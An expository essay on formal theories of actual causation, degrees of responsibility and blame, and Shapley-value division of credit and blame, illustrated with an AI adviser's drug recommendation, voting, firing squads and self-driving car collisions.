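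Listing every cause takes more work than checking one. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives the first method that provably finds all the actual causes under the modified version and nothing else. In the worst case, the number of checks grows like 3ⁿ, where n is the number of variables that can affect the outcome, because each variable may be part of the cause, frozen or left alone. Version 2 has five such variables, which gives 243. Fifteen variables give more than 14 million. Shortcuts reduce the work considerably, and Woydt and colleagues found the method practical on random models with up to 15 variables, but a realistic model of a year of medical care would have many more.

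### What "cause" leaves undecided

Suppose two companies pollute a river and the fish die. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant and company B dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies pass the but-for test, and each is a cause under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. The verdict is the same for both, although A dumped much more than B.

If 80 kilograms is enough, only company A is a cause under the modified version. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributor as well. Under the original and updated versions, whether B is a cause depends on how much A could have dumped. If A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, B is not a cause. If A could have dumped 50, B is a cause, because A's 50 kilograms would not have been enough without B's 60. Halpern suggests that degrees of responsibility and blame may handle this case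 better than a verdict of "cause" or "not a cause".

The verdict also doesn't depend on how likely the route from cause to outcome was. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* compares two people who drop a lit match near a petrol station. One is standing beside the pump. The other is two hundred feet away, but the match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station and starts the blaze. Both dropped matches are causes, since a single witness is enough. Most people would hold the second person less responsible. Advice can also lead to an outcome by an unlikely route, for instance if a patient misreads a chatbot's answer, sees a doctor for the wrong reason and happens to have a disease caught early.

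Counting causes does not give shares of credit either. In version 2 of the treatment example, the causes of the recovery under the modified version of the definition are the recommendation, the prescription and the patient's year of taking the pills. We could give each a third of the credit, but the recommendation worked only by bringing about the prescription, so those two steps would get two thirds between them and the patient's persistence only one third. Adding a variable for the pharmacist handing over the drug would make four causes and reduce the patient's share to a quarter, even though the patient did nothing differently.

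## An 11–0 vote and degrees of responsibility and blame

Calling something a cause does not specify how much it mattered. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, all eleven voters are causes of the win under the original Halpern–Pearl definition. In a 6–5 election, the six winning voters are also causes, yet each seems to have mattered more. Chockler and Halpern designed the degree of responsibility to express this difference as a number between 0 and 1.

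### Counting the changes

The number depends on how far a cause was from being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other variables whose values we would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause under the but-for test. The degree of responsibility is then

1/(k + 1)

and anything that is not a cause gets 0.

In a 6–5 win, any of the six winning voters could have reversed the result by switching. No other vote has to change, so k = 0 and each of the six has degree 1. The five people who voted for the loser have degree 0. In an 11–0 win, one voter's choice would be decisive only if exactly five of the other ten had voted for the winner. All ten did, so five of them would have to switch, which makes k = 5 and each voter's degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 win, each voter's degree is 1/501.

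Only changed values count towards k, so holding a variable at its actual value does not increase k. The formula therefore needs the original or updated Halpern–Pearl definition, because the modified definition holds other variables only at their actual values, which leaves no changes to count. Under the modified definition, however, the causes of an 11–0 win are groups of six votes, and dividing 1 by the size of the group also gives 1/6.

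Engineers use the degree of responsibility to find redundancy. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a hardware design that must eventually grant every request and grants one request three times. The design would still meet this requirement without any one of the three grants, so none passes the but-for test, but each has a degree of 1/3. A low degree can mean that a design will keep working after a fault, or that it contains parts it doesn't need.

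The formula counts changed variables but ignores the size of each change. Halpern gives the example of two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and both support Mr. B. If neither can split their block, the larger voter decides the election alone and has degree 1, while the smaller voter is not a cause and has degree 0. If splitting is allowed, the larger voter could have split 4–4, and the other 3 votes would then have decided the result. This counts as one change, so the smaller voter's degree rises to 1/2, although nobody split a block. The degree would still be 1/2 with blocks of 1,000 votes and 1 vote.

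Halpern calls the definition naive and considers some replacements. One gives the variables weights, so that changing a large block counts as a bigger change. But if a third voter with 10 votes backs Mr. G, Mr. B wins 11–10 and needs both of his supporters, and many people would give each of them degree 1 despite their unequal blocks. Another replacement uses the fraction of possible changes that would make a voter decisive. The larger voter could have divided the 8 votes in eight other ways, and three of them (5–3, 4–4 and 3–5) would have made the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter's degree is 3/8.

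### The advice, the doctor and the patient

In version 1 of the treatment example, the AI's recommendation becomes decisive if we change the doctor's opinion (G) to 0. That is one change, so the recommendation has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and by the same reasoning so does the doctor's opinion. The patient's year of pills passes the but-for test without any changes, so it has degree 1.

These numbers add up to 2, so they cannot be shares of one recovery. Nothing in the definition justifies halving them to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the result would again depend on which causes we list. The same problem arises in elections, where the winning voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6 after an 11–0 win and to 6 after a 6–5 win.

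In version 2, the recovery depends on the advice if we hold the doctor's unprompted prescription (B) at its actual value of 0. This doesn't require changing any variable from its actual value, so the advice has degree of responsibility 1.

If a doctor never forgets to prescribe a favoured drug, a modeller may refuse to hold B at 0 when the AI is silent. The advice is then decisive only if we suppose that the doctor has no opinion about the drug. That is one change, so the degree of responsibility falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same two answers for Suzy's throw at the bottle. Her degree is 1 if we may imagine Billy's accurate throw missing, and 1/2 if we may not.

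| Factor | Version 1 | Version 2, doctor might forget | Version 2, doctor never forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendation | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Doctor's judgement | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient's year of pills | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 1 1/2 |

The law doesn't always treat responsibility as a fixed quantity either. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each thrower's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. If both rocks were needed, each thrower's degree is 1. Charging each thrower $100 times their degree would collect $100 in the first case and $200 in the second.

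### The firing squad

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known, but people usually act without knowing all of them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given the agent's beliefs before acting. If s stands for a situation the agent considers possible, Pr(s) for its probability and dr(s) for the degree of responsibility the action would have in it, then

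degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × dr(s)

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets, the other nine have blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has which. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But each thought beforehand that he had a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot, so each has degree of blame 1/10. Mistaken beliefs can make the two measures differ completely. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain he had blanks, his degree of responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

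We can prevent people from escaping blame through ignorance by basing the degree of blame on the beliefs the agent should have had. In Chockler and Halpern's case of the doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure, a lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked. A doctor who had checked would have expected the harm, so the degree of blame based on those beliefs is high.

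The same reasoning applies when an AI adviser recommends a drug to a doctor who has no opinion about it, and three years later the drug damages the patient's liver. The patient would not have taken the drug without the advice, so the advice has degree of responsibility 1 for the damage. If no trial had lasted long enough to reveal the effect, and there was no other reason to suspect it, the adviser's degree of blame is 0. If published studies had reported such damage in one patient in a hundred, and the adviser should have known this, its degree of blame is 1/100. If a routine blood test would have shown that this patient was susceptible, and the adviser should have asked for one, its degree of blame is close to 1. If the doctor had independently favoured the drug, as in version 1, each of these figures would be halved.

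The degree of blame also depends on when the beliefs were held. Once the patient is ill, everyone has more reason to suspect the drug, so calculating with those later beliefs gives a higher figure. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used the agent's actual beliefs beforehand, the beliefs the agent should have had, and the beliefs held afterwards.

The arithmetic also works for good outcomes, so it can measure expected credit. An AI usually doesn't know what the doctor already thinks. Suppose it considers three situations equally likely: version 1, version 2 with a doctor who might forget, and a doctor with no opinion. In all three, the patient takes the pills and recovers. The advice's degree of responsibility for the recovery is 1/2 in the first situation and 1 in the other two, so its expected degree of responsibility is 5/6.

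### Comparing the alternatives

Someone judging an adviser may also want to know what else the adviser could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build this comparison into a degree of blameworthiness. Let p(a) be the probability of the bad outcome if the agent performs action a, and p(a′) its probability under an alternative a′. The difference the choice makes is

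δ = max(0, p(a) − p(a′))

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more. With c for the cost of an action, the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The modeller chooses N, which must exceed the cost of every available action. A larger N gives cost less weight as an excuse. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure among the alternatives.

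Suppose an adviser recommends a drug that injures 3% of patients, when ordering a test first would have reduced this to 1%. If the test costs 40 units more than doing without it and N is 100, the degree of blameworthiness is the 0.02 difference in probability multiplied by (100 − 40)/100, or 0.012. Cost also explains why we don't blame Bob for failing to save Tom when he could have done so only by giving up his own life, even though his choice changed the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1.

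Blameworthiness always concerns a particular outcome. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it would lower the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2 but would not help the other five. If the two options have equal costs, someone who leaves the lever alone has blameworthiness 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for each of the others. Having a better option doesn't make someone blameworthy for harms which that option would not have prevented.

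For praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action only with a default, which is often doing nothing. Otherwise, their formula would give Bob the maximum score for Tom's survival because he could have shot Tom and didn't. They give more praise for actions that require more sacrifice and none for outcomes the agent did not intend. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. If the default is silence, an AI that thought the doctor had a 70% chance of prescribing the drug anyway could have expected its advice to raise the chance of recovery by at most 30 percentage points.

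Comparing probabilities in this way can assign little blame to each member of a group that causes harm. If every fisherman in a fleet justifiably expects the others to overfish, each expects their own restraint to achieve little, so each has low blameworthiness when the stock collapses. The fleet as a whole could have prevented the collapse, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. Dividing the group's blame among its members requires another rule, such as the Shapley value.

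In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) objects to relying on the probability of the outcome alone. In a firing squad where everyone has live bullets and is certain that the others will shoot, no one expects to affect the prisoner's chances. If responsibility required such an effect, none of them would be responsible for the death, which Beckers finds unacceptable.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed that an agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent's action caused it and the agent failed to minimise the probability of causing it. Beckers responds with a counterexample in which two assassins can set off a bomb using separate switches. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on switch 1, which is enough to explode the bomb. He turns on switch 2, which makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, his switch causes the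 explosion only if switch 1 is off, so he has a 40% chance of being a cause. If he had left switch 2 off, there would have been a 60% chance that his inaction was one of two sufficient causes. Braham and van Hees's condition would therefore excuse him because he minimised his chance of causing the explosion, even though he raised the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

Beckers combines the two ideas. An agent is responsible for an outcome if two conditions hold:

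- Causal condition: the action caused the outcome, according to Beckers's Counterfactual NESS definition.
- Epistemic condition: the agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely while making the agent less likely to cause it.

The definition also assumes that the agent controlled the action. Beckers considers a current AI system to control any action that results from its program running correctly.

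In version 1 of the treatment example, suppose the AI is certain that the doctor will prescribe the drug and that the patient will take it. Its advice cannot make recovery more likely, but it can make the AI one of the causes, whereas silence would not. The AI is therefore responsible for the recovery under Beckers's definition. Beckers also defines the degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it. Here the first increase is 0 and the second is 1, so the degree is whatever value the modeller chooses for α.

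### Players in a team game

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgements follow the formula 1/(k + 1). *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reviews two earlier experiments. In one, teams of four estimated how many triangles a complicated figure contained. People gave a player less credit or blame when more changes would have been needed to make that player's result decisive, as the formula predicts. But they also blamed players more for larger errors, even when the size of the error made no difference to the team.

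In the other experiment, a team won if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did too. When all four failed, two of the other players' results would have had to change for any one player's result to be decisive, so the formula gives each player a degree of responsibility of 1/3. But people blamed C and D more than A and B.

Lagnado and colleagues suspected that people also consider how important someone seemed before the outcome, which they called "criticality". If several bystanders fail to stop an attack that any one of them could have stopped, each passes the but-for test and gets degree 1, however many are present. But a lone bystander seems more responsible than one in a crowd. In the researchers' simplest model, a player whose success is indispensable has criticality 1, and each of n players who can substitute for one another has criticality 1/n.

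Forty people recruited online judged contestants in a game that required clicking on a moving dot. Some teams needed only one player to succeed, some needed everyone to succeed, and others had mixed rules. Participants first rated how critical player A was to a team's result. They then saw who had succeeded and rated how responsible A was for the result.

When the team's rules stayed the same, ratings of responsibility followed the formula's order. On a scale from 0 to 100, A's rating averaged 48 when two changes would have made A decisive and 58 when one would have. In two cases where A was already decisive, the averages were 82 and 90. But criticality also had a large effect. With two changes needed, the average was 54 if the team could not win without A and 31 if a teammate could have substituted. With one change needed, it was 66 if A was indispensable and 25 if A had two possible substitutes.

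People's judgements could reverse the formula's order. When all four players failed, A's degree of responsibility under the formula was 1 if the team needed only one success, because A's success alone would have been enough, and 1/4 if it needed four. Participants held A more responsible when the team needed four.

The formula alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, and adding criticality raised this to 0.90. Criticality combined with the plain but-for test instead of the formula gave 0.89. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that criticality matters than that responsibility falls exactly as 1/(k + 1). The participants also knew the rules of each game and saw every player's result, while people judging year-old advice rarely know this much.

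If people judge treatments as they judge these games, they should give the patient in version 1 more responsibility than either the AI or the doctor. The patient was indispensable, while the AI and the doctor could substitute for each other.

### Does causation come in degrees?

Philosophers disagree about whether numbers like these measure causation. Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation*, think that one cause can contribute more than another. They start from the NESS test and favour a measure that generalises the Penrose–Banzhaf index of voting power. A member's ordinary index is the number of winning groups in which that member is indispensable, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

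In version 1, three groups of causes are enough for recovery: the advice and the pills, the doctor's judgement and the pills, and all three together. The advice is indispensable in one group, the doctor's judgement in one and the pills in three, so the ordinary index gives them 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these figures add up to 1. But they would be the same in version 2, because the index depends only on which combinations suffice, not on how the recovery came about.

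Alex Kaiserman separates causing from contributing. He holds that calling something a cause means saying it was one of several events that together caused the outcome. Causation itself then has no degrees, just as it makes no sense to say that one member of a ring of people surrounds a tree more than another does. The members can still make larger or smaller contributions to what they do together.

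Sartorio's *More of a Cause?* (2019) also rejects degrees of contribution. Some writers on the ethics of war argue that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. Sartorio thinks this argument appeals to a quantity that doesn't exist. If it did, we could measure it by how close a cause came to being sufficient for the outcome or by how close it came to being necessary. The two measures can conflict, and Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between them.

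*Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio's summary of the argument, illustrates the conflict with a bean dish. Black beans make up much of the dish, but any other beans would work. The recipe needs only a little cilantro, but no other herb can replace it. The beans contribute more when judged by sufficiency, and the cilantro contributes more when judged by necessity. Sartorio concludes that it makes no sense to ask which contributes more overall.

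Chockler and Halpern's formula measures how close a cause is to being necessary, rather than sufficient, for the outcome. If two assassins fire at once and either bullet would have killed the victim, each shot has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it took both bullets to kill the victim, each shot has degree 1. A measure of closeness to sufficiency would reverse this ranking.

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees can exist and be useful without a unique measure. ("Token" causality is causation in a particular case.) They also argue that degrees are part of how people think about causes. In one set of experiments, participants sometimes reported complete confidence that something was a weak cause. This counts against the view of some critics, who suspect that people who call something a weak cause are merely unsure whether it was a cause.

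They also argue that scientists often have too many causes to deal with. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. Listing every factor that contributed to obesity in one town would not help anyone decide what to change, so researchers need a way to rank the factors, even if different purposes call for different rankings.

This is a good reply for understanding or preventing something, since people can use several rankings at once. It is weaker for dividing credit or money, because each party can then choose the measure that favours it. For the recovery in version 1, the index gives the patient 3/5, while degrees of responsibility scaled to add up to 1 give the patient 1/2. Illari and colleagues agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. Anyone dividing the credit for the recovery therefore has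 to defend a rule on other grounds, such as fairness to the contributors.

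## Shapley's rule for dividing a joint gain

The Shapley value, introduced by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953, is the best-known rule that people defend as fair. It belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might share the proceeds. We imagine the contributors joining one at a time and credit each with the amount the result gains when it joins. Because that amount depends on who has already joined, we average each contributor's credit over every possible order.

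### One recovery in six orders

To apply the rule, we need a value function v, which gives what each group of contributors would have achieved. In the treatment example, v(S) is 1 if the group S would have brought about the recovery and 0 otherwise. Any contributor outside S stays at the baseline, so the AI is silent, the doctor has no opinion, or the patient doesn't take the pills. In version 1, v(S) is 1 if S contains the patient's year of pills (H) and at least one of the AI's advice (A) and the doctor's judgement (G).

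Three contributors can join in six orders:

| Order | Added by A | Added by G | Added by H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, G, H | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, H, G | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G, A, H | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G, H, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H, A, G | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H, G, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The patient completes the recovery in every order except the two that start with H. The advice completes it only in the order H, A, G, where it arrives after the patient and before the doctor. So the patient gets 2/3 of the credit, and the advice and the doctor's judgement get 1/6 each.

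With more contributors, it is easier to count groups than orders. If there are n contributors, the share of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is i's marginal contribution, the amount i adds to S. The advice adds something only to the group {H}, which gives 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6.

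There are eight possible groups, counting the empty one, and we have observed the result only for the group of all three. The other seven values describe things that didn't happen, so we need a causal model of the case to estimate them before we can apply Shapley's rule.

### Why average in this way?

Shapley showed that this is the only rule that meets four axioms. Three are on the earlier list of demands: efficiency, symmetry (equal contributors get equal shares) and the null player axiom (a non-contributor gets nothing). The fourth is additivity, which requires that if a result is the sum of two others, each contributor's share of it is the sum of their shares in those two.

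We can derive the shares in version 1 from the axioms without listing any orders. If a result of 1 required both A and H, and G made no difference, G would get nothing by the null player axiom, and A and H would get 1/2 each by symmetry and efficiency. Likewise, if the result required G and H, each of them would get 1/2, and if it required all three, each would get 1/3. The recovery in version 1 equals the first result plus the second minus the third. Subtracting the third keeps a recovery with all three present from counting twice. By additivity, the advice gets 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the patient gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

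None of the four axioms is redundant. For instance, an equal split satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity, but it gives a share to every listed contributor, even one that adds nothing, such as the doctor's tie.

The calculation relies on additivity, but additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a principle of fairness. It is not obvious why credit for a real recovery should depend on credit for three imaginary ones. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young showed that efficiency and symmetry are enough if the other two axioms are replaced with a monotonicity requirement: if a contributor adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, their share must be at least as large in the first. Only the Shapley value meets all three requirements. Young's version is easier to accept because it bases people's credit on what they themselves add.

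The Banzhaf index uses the same marginal contributions but weights every group equally, at 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n contributors, or 1/4 for three. The patient scores 3/4 for completing three groups, and the advice and the doctor's judgement score 1/4 each for completing one. These scores add up to 5/4, and dividing each by 5/4 gives the earlier shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The rescaled index satisfies efficiency and symmetry, so by Young's result it must violate monotonicity in some cases.

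### What the axioms leave open

The axioms determine the shares once we have a list of contributors and a value function. They don't determine either of those.

Version 2 of the treatment example gives the same shares as version 1, because the value function records only which groups secure the recovery, and these are the same in both versions. A rule that uses only such a value function cannot distinguish advice that caused the recovery from a backup that contributed nothing to it.

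One could account for the actual sequence by keeping only the three orders in which the advice comes before the doctor's judgement. The advice then gets 1/3, the doctor nothing and the patient 2/3. But this abandons symmetry and rewards people for acting early.

The shares also depend on how we list the contributors. Suppose one company runs the AI model, another supplies the patient records it reads, and neither can produce the recommendation alone. If we count them as two contributors, each gets 1/12, so the AI's combined share is still 1/6. But the doctor's share rises from 1/6 to 1/4 and the patient's falls from 2/3 to 7/12. The doctor's share rises without the doctor doing anything more, because the doctor now joins before the AI is complete in a larger fraction of the orders. If either company could produce the recommendation alone, the doctor's share would fall to 1/12.

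| Modelling choice | Advice | Doctor's judgement | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 or 2, compared with silence | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| AI as two companies, both needed | 1/6 | 1/4 | 7/12 |
| AI as two companies, either enough | 1/6 | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| Pharmacist added (gets 5/12) | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Patient's persistence taken for granted | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Doctor's opinion taken for granted | 0 | – | 1 |
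| Version 1, compared with wrong advice | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Version 2, compared with wrong advice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two rows change only the baseline. In version 2 the doctor would have followed wrong advice too, so the doctor's judgement adds nothing to any group. The advice and the patient therefore share the credit equally.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses invented but plausible figures to show how much the grouping of contributors can matter. An Indian state with 10 million people spends $60 million and vaccinates 30% of them. A charity spends $100,000 on reminders, which raises the figure to 35%. If the state counts as one contributor, it shares the extra 500,000 vaccinations equally with the charity, which gets credit for 250,000 at $0.40 each. If the state counts as ten agencies, all of them needed, the charity's share is one eleventh, or about 45,000 vaccinations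 at $2.20 each. The charity still looks cheaper than the state, which spends roughly $17 or $18 per vaccination, but the charity's cost per vaccination is more than five times higher when the state is counted as ten contributors instead of one.

If an AI company is allowed to make these choices after it knows the result, it can raise its share from 1/6 to 1/2 by treating the patient's persistence as part of the background. Researchers have applied the rule to hospital decisions, runs of software agents and online advertising, where the same choices arise.

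### Dividing the blame of a group

The Shapley value can divide blame as well as credit. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, apply it to a version of the overfishing problem in which 100 fishermen share a lake and the fish die out if ten or more of them overfish.

They first define a group's blameworthiness by comparing the actual probability of the bad outcome with its probability under another arrangement the group could have made, such as a fine for overfishing. As with individuals, they allow for the arrangement's cost and take the highest figure among the possible arrangements. If no two fishermen share a language, coordination is so hard that the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. If a fine would have been easy to impose and effective, it is close to 1. The Shapley value then divides the group's blameworthiness among its members. When the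 total is close to 1 and the 100 fishermen are interchangeable, each gets about 1/100.

Applying the definition requires an estimate of what a group could have arranged and at what cost. Friedenberg and Halpern concede that a full model of how people might come to cooperate may be impossible to build, so they let the modeller assign a cost directly to each possible result of cooperating. That makes the calculation manageable, but much of the answer depends on the modeller's guess.

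Their worked example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a good bill. Five members vote no and the bill fails. The first member believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could apply social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, and raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000. If all seven had applied pressure and she had still voted no, the bill's chance of passing would have risen by about 0.453. Adjusting for cost reduces this to 0.390, which is the group's blameworthiness, and her share of it is 0.073.

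| Member's beliefs and vote | Group's blameworthiness | Member's share |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote costs 500, not 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds 3 points per person, not 5 | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Others have a 40% chance of voting yes, not 60% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

In the third row the group's blameworthiness falls and the member's share rises. Pressure would have achieved less, so her own vote mattered more. Even the member who voted yes gets some blame, since she could have pressed the others.

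Each row uses a different member's beliefs and so divides a different total. Efficiency holds within a row, but the members' shares need not add up if each share is calculated from that member's own beliefs. A court or employer that wanted one division for the whole committee would have to choose one set of beliefs for everybody.

Some philosophers would not divide the total at all. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that a group can be responsible without each member being responsible for a particular amount, just as no ingredient of a good stew is responsible for a particular amount of its flavour. They take Cooper to be rejecting efficiency. If Cooper is right, any set of shares that adds up to the group's blame is a convention, though it may be a useful one, for example when several defendants must split a bill.

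### Two cars on a snowy road

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the rule to events that involve chance. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. Even if it brakes, the first car fails to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. They collide if neither stops. In fact neither car brakes, so the collision is certain.

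To get a value function, Mu and Najib assume that any car outside the group does whatever makes a collision least likely, which here means braking:

- Neither car in the group (both brake): 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- Only the first car in the group (the second brakes): 0.6
- Only the second car in the group (the first brakes): 0.2
- Both cars in the group (neither brakes): 1

A risk of 0.12 would have remained even if both cars had braked, so 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 is available for division. With two cars there are two orders of joining:

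First car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
Second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car gets the larger share because its brakes would probably have worked. If both cars had braked and collided anyway, each would have received a share of 0, and the collision would count as bad luck.

The weak point is the assumption about cars outside the group, which compares each car with the best conduct available. That baseline is not always the relevant one. Suppose the first car had priority at this junction, so its normal conduct was to drive on. If we use that as its baseline and keep braking as the baseline for the second car, the first car's failure to brake adds nothing to any group. Its share falls from 0.64 to 0 and the second car's share becomes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the second car now takes all of the blame even though the physical facts are the same.

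Triantafyllou and colleagues describe another collision that shows why traffic rules might matter here. One driver ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. The other obeys every rule but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A method based only on outcomes assigns more blame to the second driver.

The assumption also works badly for credit. Mu and Najib suggest that, when the outcome is desirable, we could assume that agents outside the group do their best to bring it about. In the treatment example, the AI, the doctor and the patient all did the right thing. If we assume they would have done so anyway, every group has value 1, including the empty one, and there is no credit to divide. To divide credit, we need a baseline that assumes less of the agents outside the group, such as silence or usual practice.

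### Blamed more for doing better

The 2021 paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues, which supplied the earlier list of demands on a rule for dividing blame, also compares several rules against that list. Of these rules, only Shapley's meets Young's three demands. But it can give an agent more blame for doing better, which violates the demand they call performance monotonicity.

Their counterexample has two agents, each of whom picks 0, 1 or 2. The pair earns

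- nothing if both pick 0
- 2 if both pick 2, or if one picks 2 and the other picks 0
- 0.9 in every other case.

Suppose both agents pick 0. They earn nothing when they could have earned 2, so there are 2 units of blame. Either agent alone could have prevented the loss by picking 2, so the two are symmetrical and get 1 unit each.

Now the first agent switches to 1, so the pair earns 0.9 and the shortfall is only 1.1. The second agent can no longer reduce the shortfall, because every pair that contains a 1 earns 0.9. It is now a null player and gets no blame, so the first agent gets all of it. The first agent's blame rises from 1 to 1.1 even though its switch improved the result.

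The proof relies on efficiency (the shares add up to the total), symmetry (equal contributors get equal shares) and the null player axiom (non-contributors get nothing), not on Shapley's formula itself. Any rule with all three properties therefore violates performance monotonicity, which means an agent will sometimes do better and be blamed more.

How much this matters depends on how people use the shares. In the example, an agent that wanted to minimise its blame would do best by picking 2, which removes the shortfall. But if it can't find that option, or can improve only in small steps, as AI systems often do in training, every small step from 0 to 1 looks like a mistake. In a simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, one agent could accept a penalty to override another's moves on a grid, and it used a model of the other agent's behaviour to plan its overrides. An accurate model produced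 the best results, but it did not minimise the overriding agent's blame under either the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

The simplest rule that does satisfy performance monotonicity blames each agent for the amount by which it alone could have improved the result. This is the but-for test with amounts instead of a yes or no, and it has the same faults. In another simulation, four agents all made the wrong move. The rule assigned too much blame in total when any one agent could have corrected the outcome, and none when at least two were needed. Shapley's rule assigned the correct total in both cases.

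Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For each group of agents, it divides the improvement the group could have made equally among the pivotal members, those who add something to at least one group. It then averages these shares over all nonempty groups. In the counterexample, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to 0.73 when that agent improves.

Average participation gives up efficiency, so its shares can add up to less than the total. After the improvement, it leaves 0.37 of the 1.1 units of blame unassigned. In the treatment example, it gives the patient 8/42 of the credit for the recovery and the advice and the doctor's judgement 5/42 each, which leaves 4/7 unassigned. It also guarantees performance monotonicity only when the same agents are pivotal before and after the change. If we replace the 0.9 in the counterexample with 0.1, the first agent's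 blame rises from 1 to about 1.27 under average participation too.

The researchers also tested cases where the agents' behaviour was not known exactly. Shapley shares calculated from a best estimate of that behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A more cautious method avoids this by calculating an agent's blame under every pattern of behaviour that fits the evidence and using the lowest figure. This never gave anyone too much blame, but it left more of the blame unassigned as the evidence got worse. If the advice was given a year ago and nobody recorded what the doctor thought at the time, this method might assign very little.

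### The trapped miners

So far the shares have concerned past results. Some people also want to use them to decide what to do. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that this is a mistake, though he does not mention Shapley.

A hundred miners are trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift and save them all. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person will take your place if you don't go. You could instead save ten other people elsewhere by yourself.

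Under what Parfit calls the Share-of-the-Total View, the good you do is your share of what the group achieves. If you and four others go to the platform, you save a hundred miners together, or twenty each. That is more than the ten people you could save elsewhere, so on this view you should go to the platform. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so the ten die needlessly.

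One could revise the view by subtracting from your share whatever you take away from other people's shares. Without you, the other four would have saved twenty-five lives each. Your joining reduces each of their shares by five, or twenty in total, so your contribution is 20 − 20 = 0. The revised view correctly implies that you should save the ten instead.

In Parfit's next case, there are only four possible rescuers, all four are needed to save a hundred people, and you could save fifty others instead. Your share of the joint rescue is twenty-five, and joining takes nothing away from the other rescuers' shares. On the revised view, you should save the fifty, so the hundred die. To get this case right, we must also add whatever you contribute to other people's shares. By joining, you raise the shares of the other three from 0 to 25 each, so your total is 25 + 75 = 100. Each of the others also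 has a total of 100.

The shares now add up to four hundred, so they are no longer shares of a hundred lives. Parfit accepts this because each rescuer, with the others' help, does save a hundred people. The much simpler principle that remains is that an act benefits people most if its consequence is that people are benefited most.

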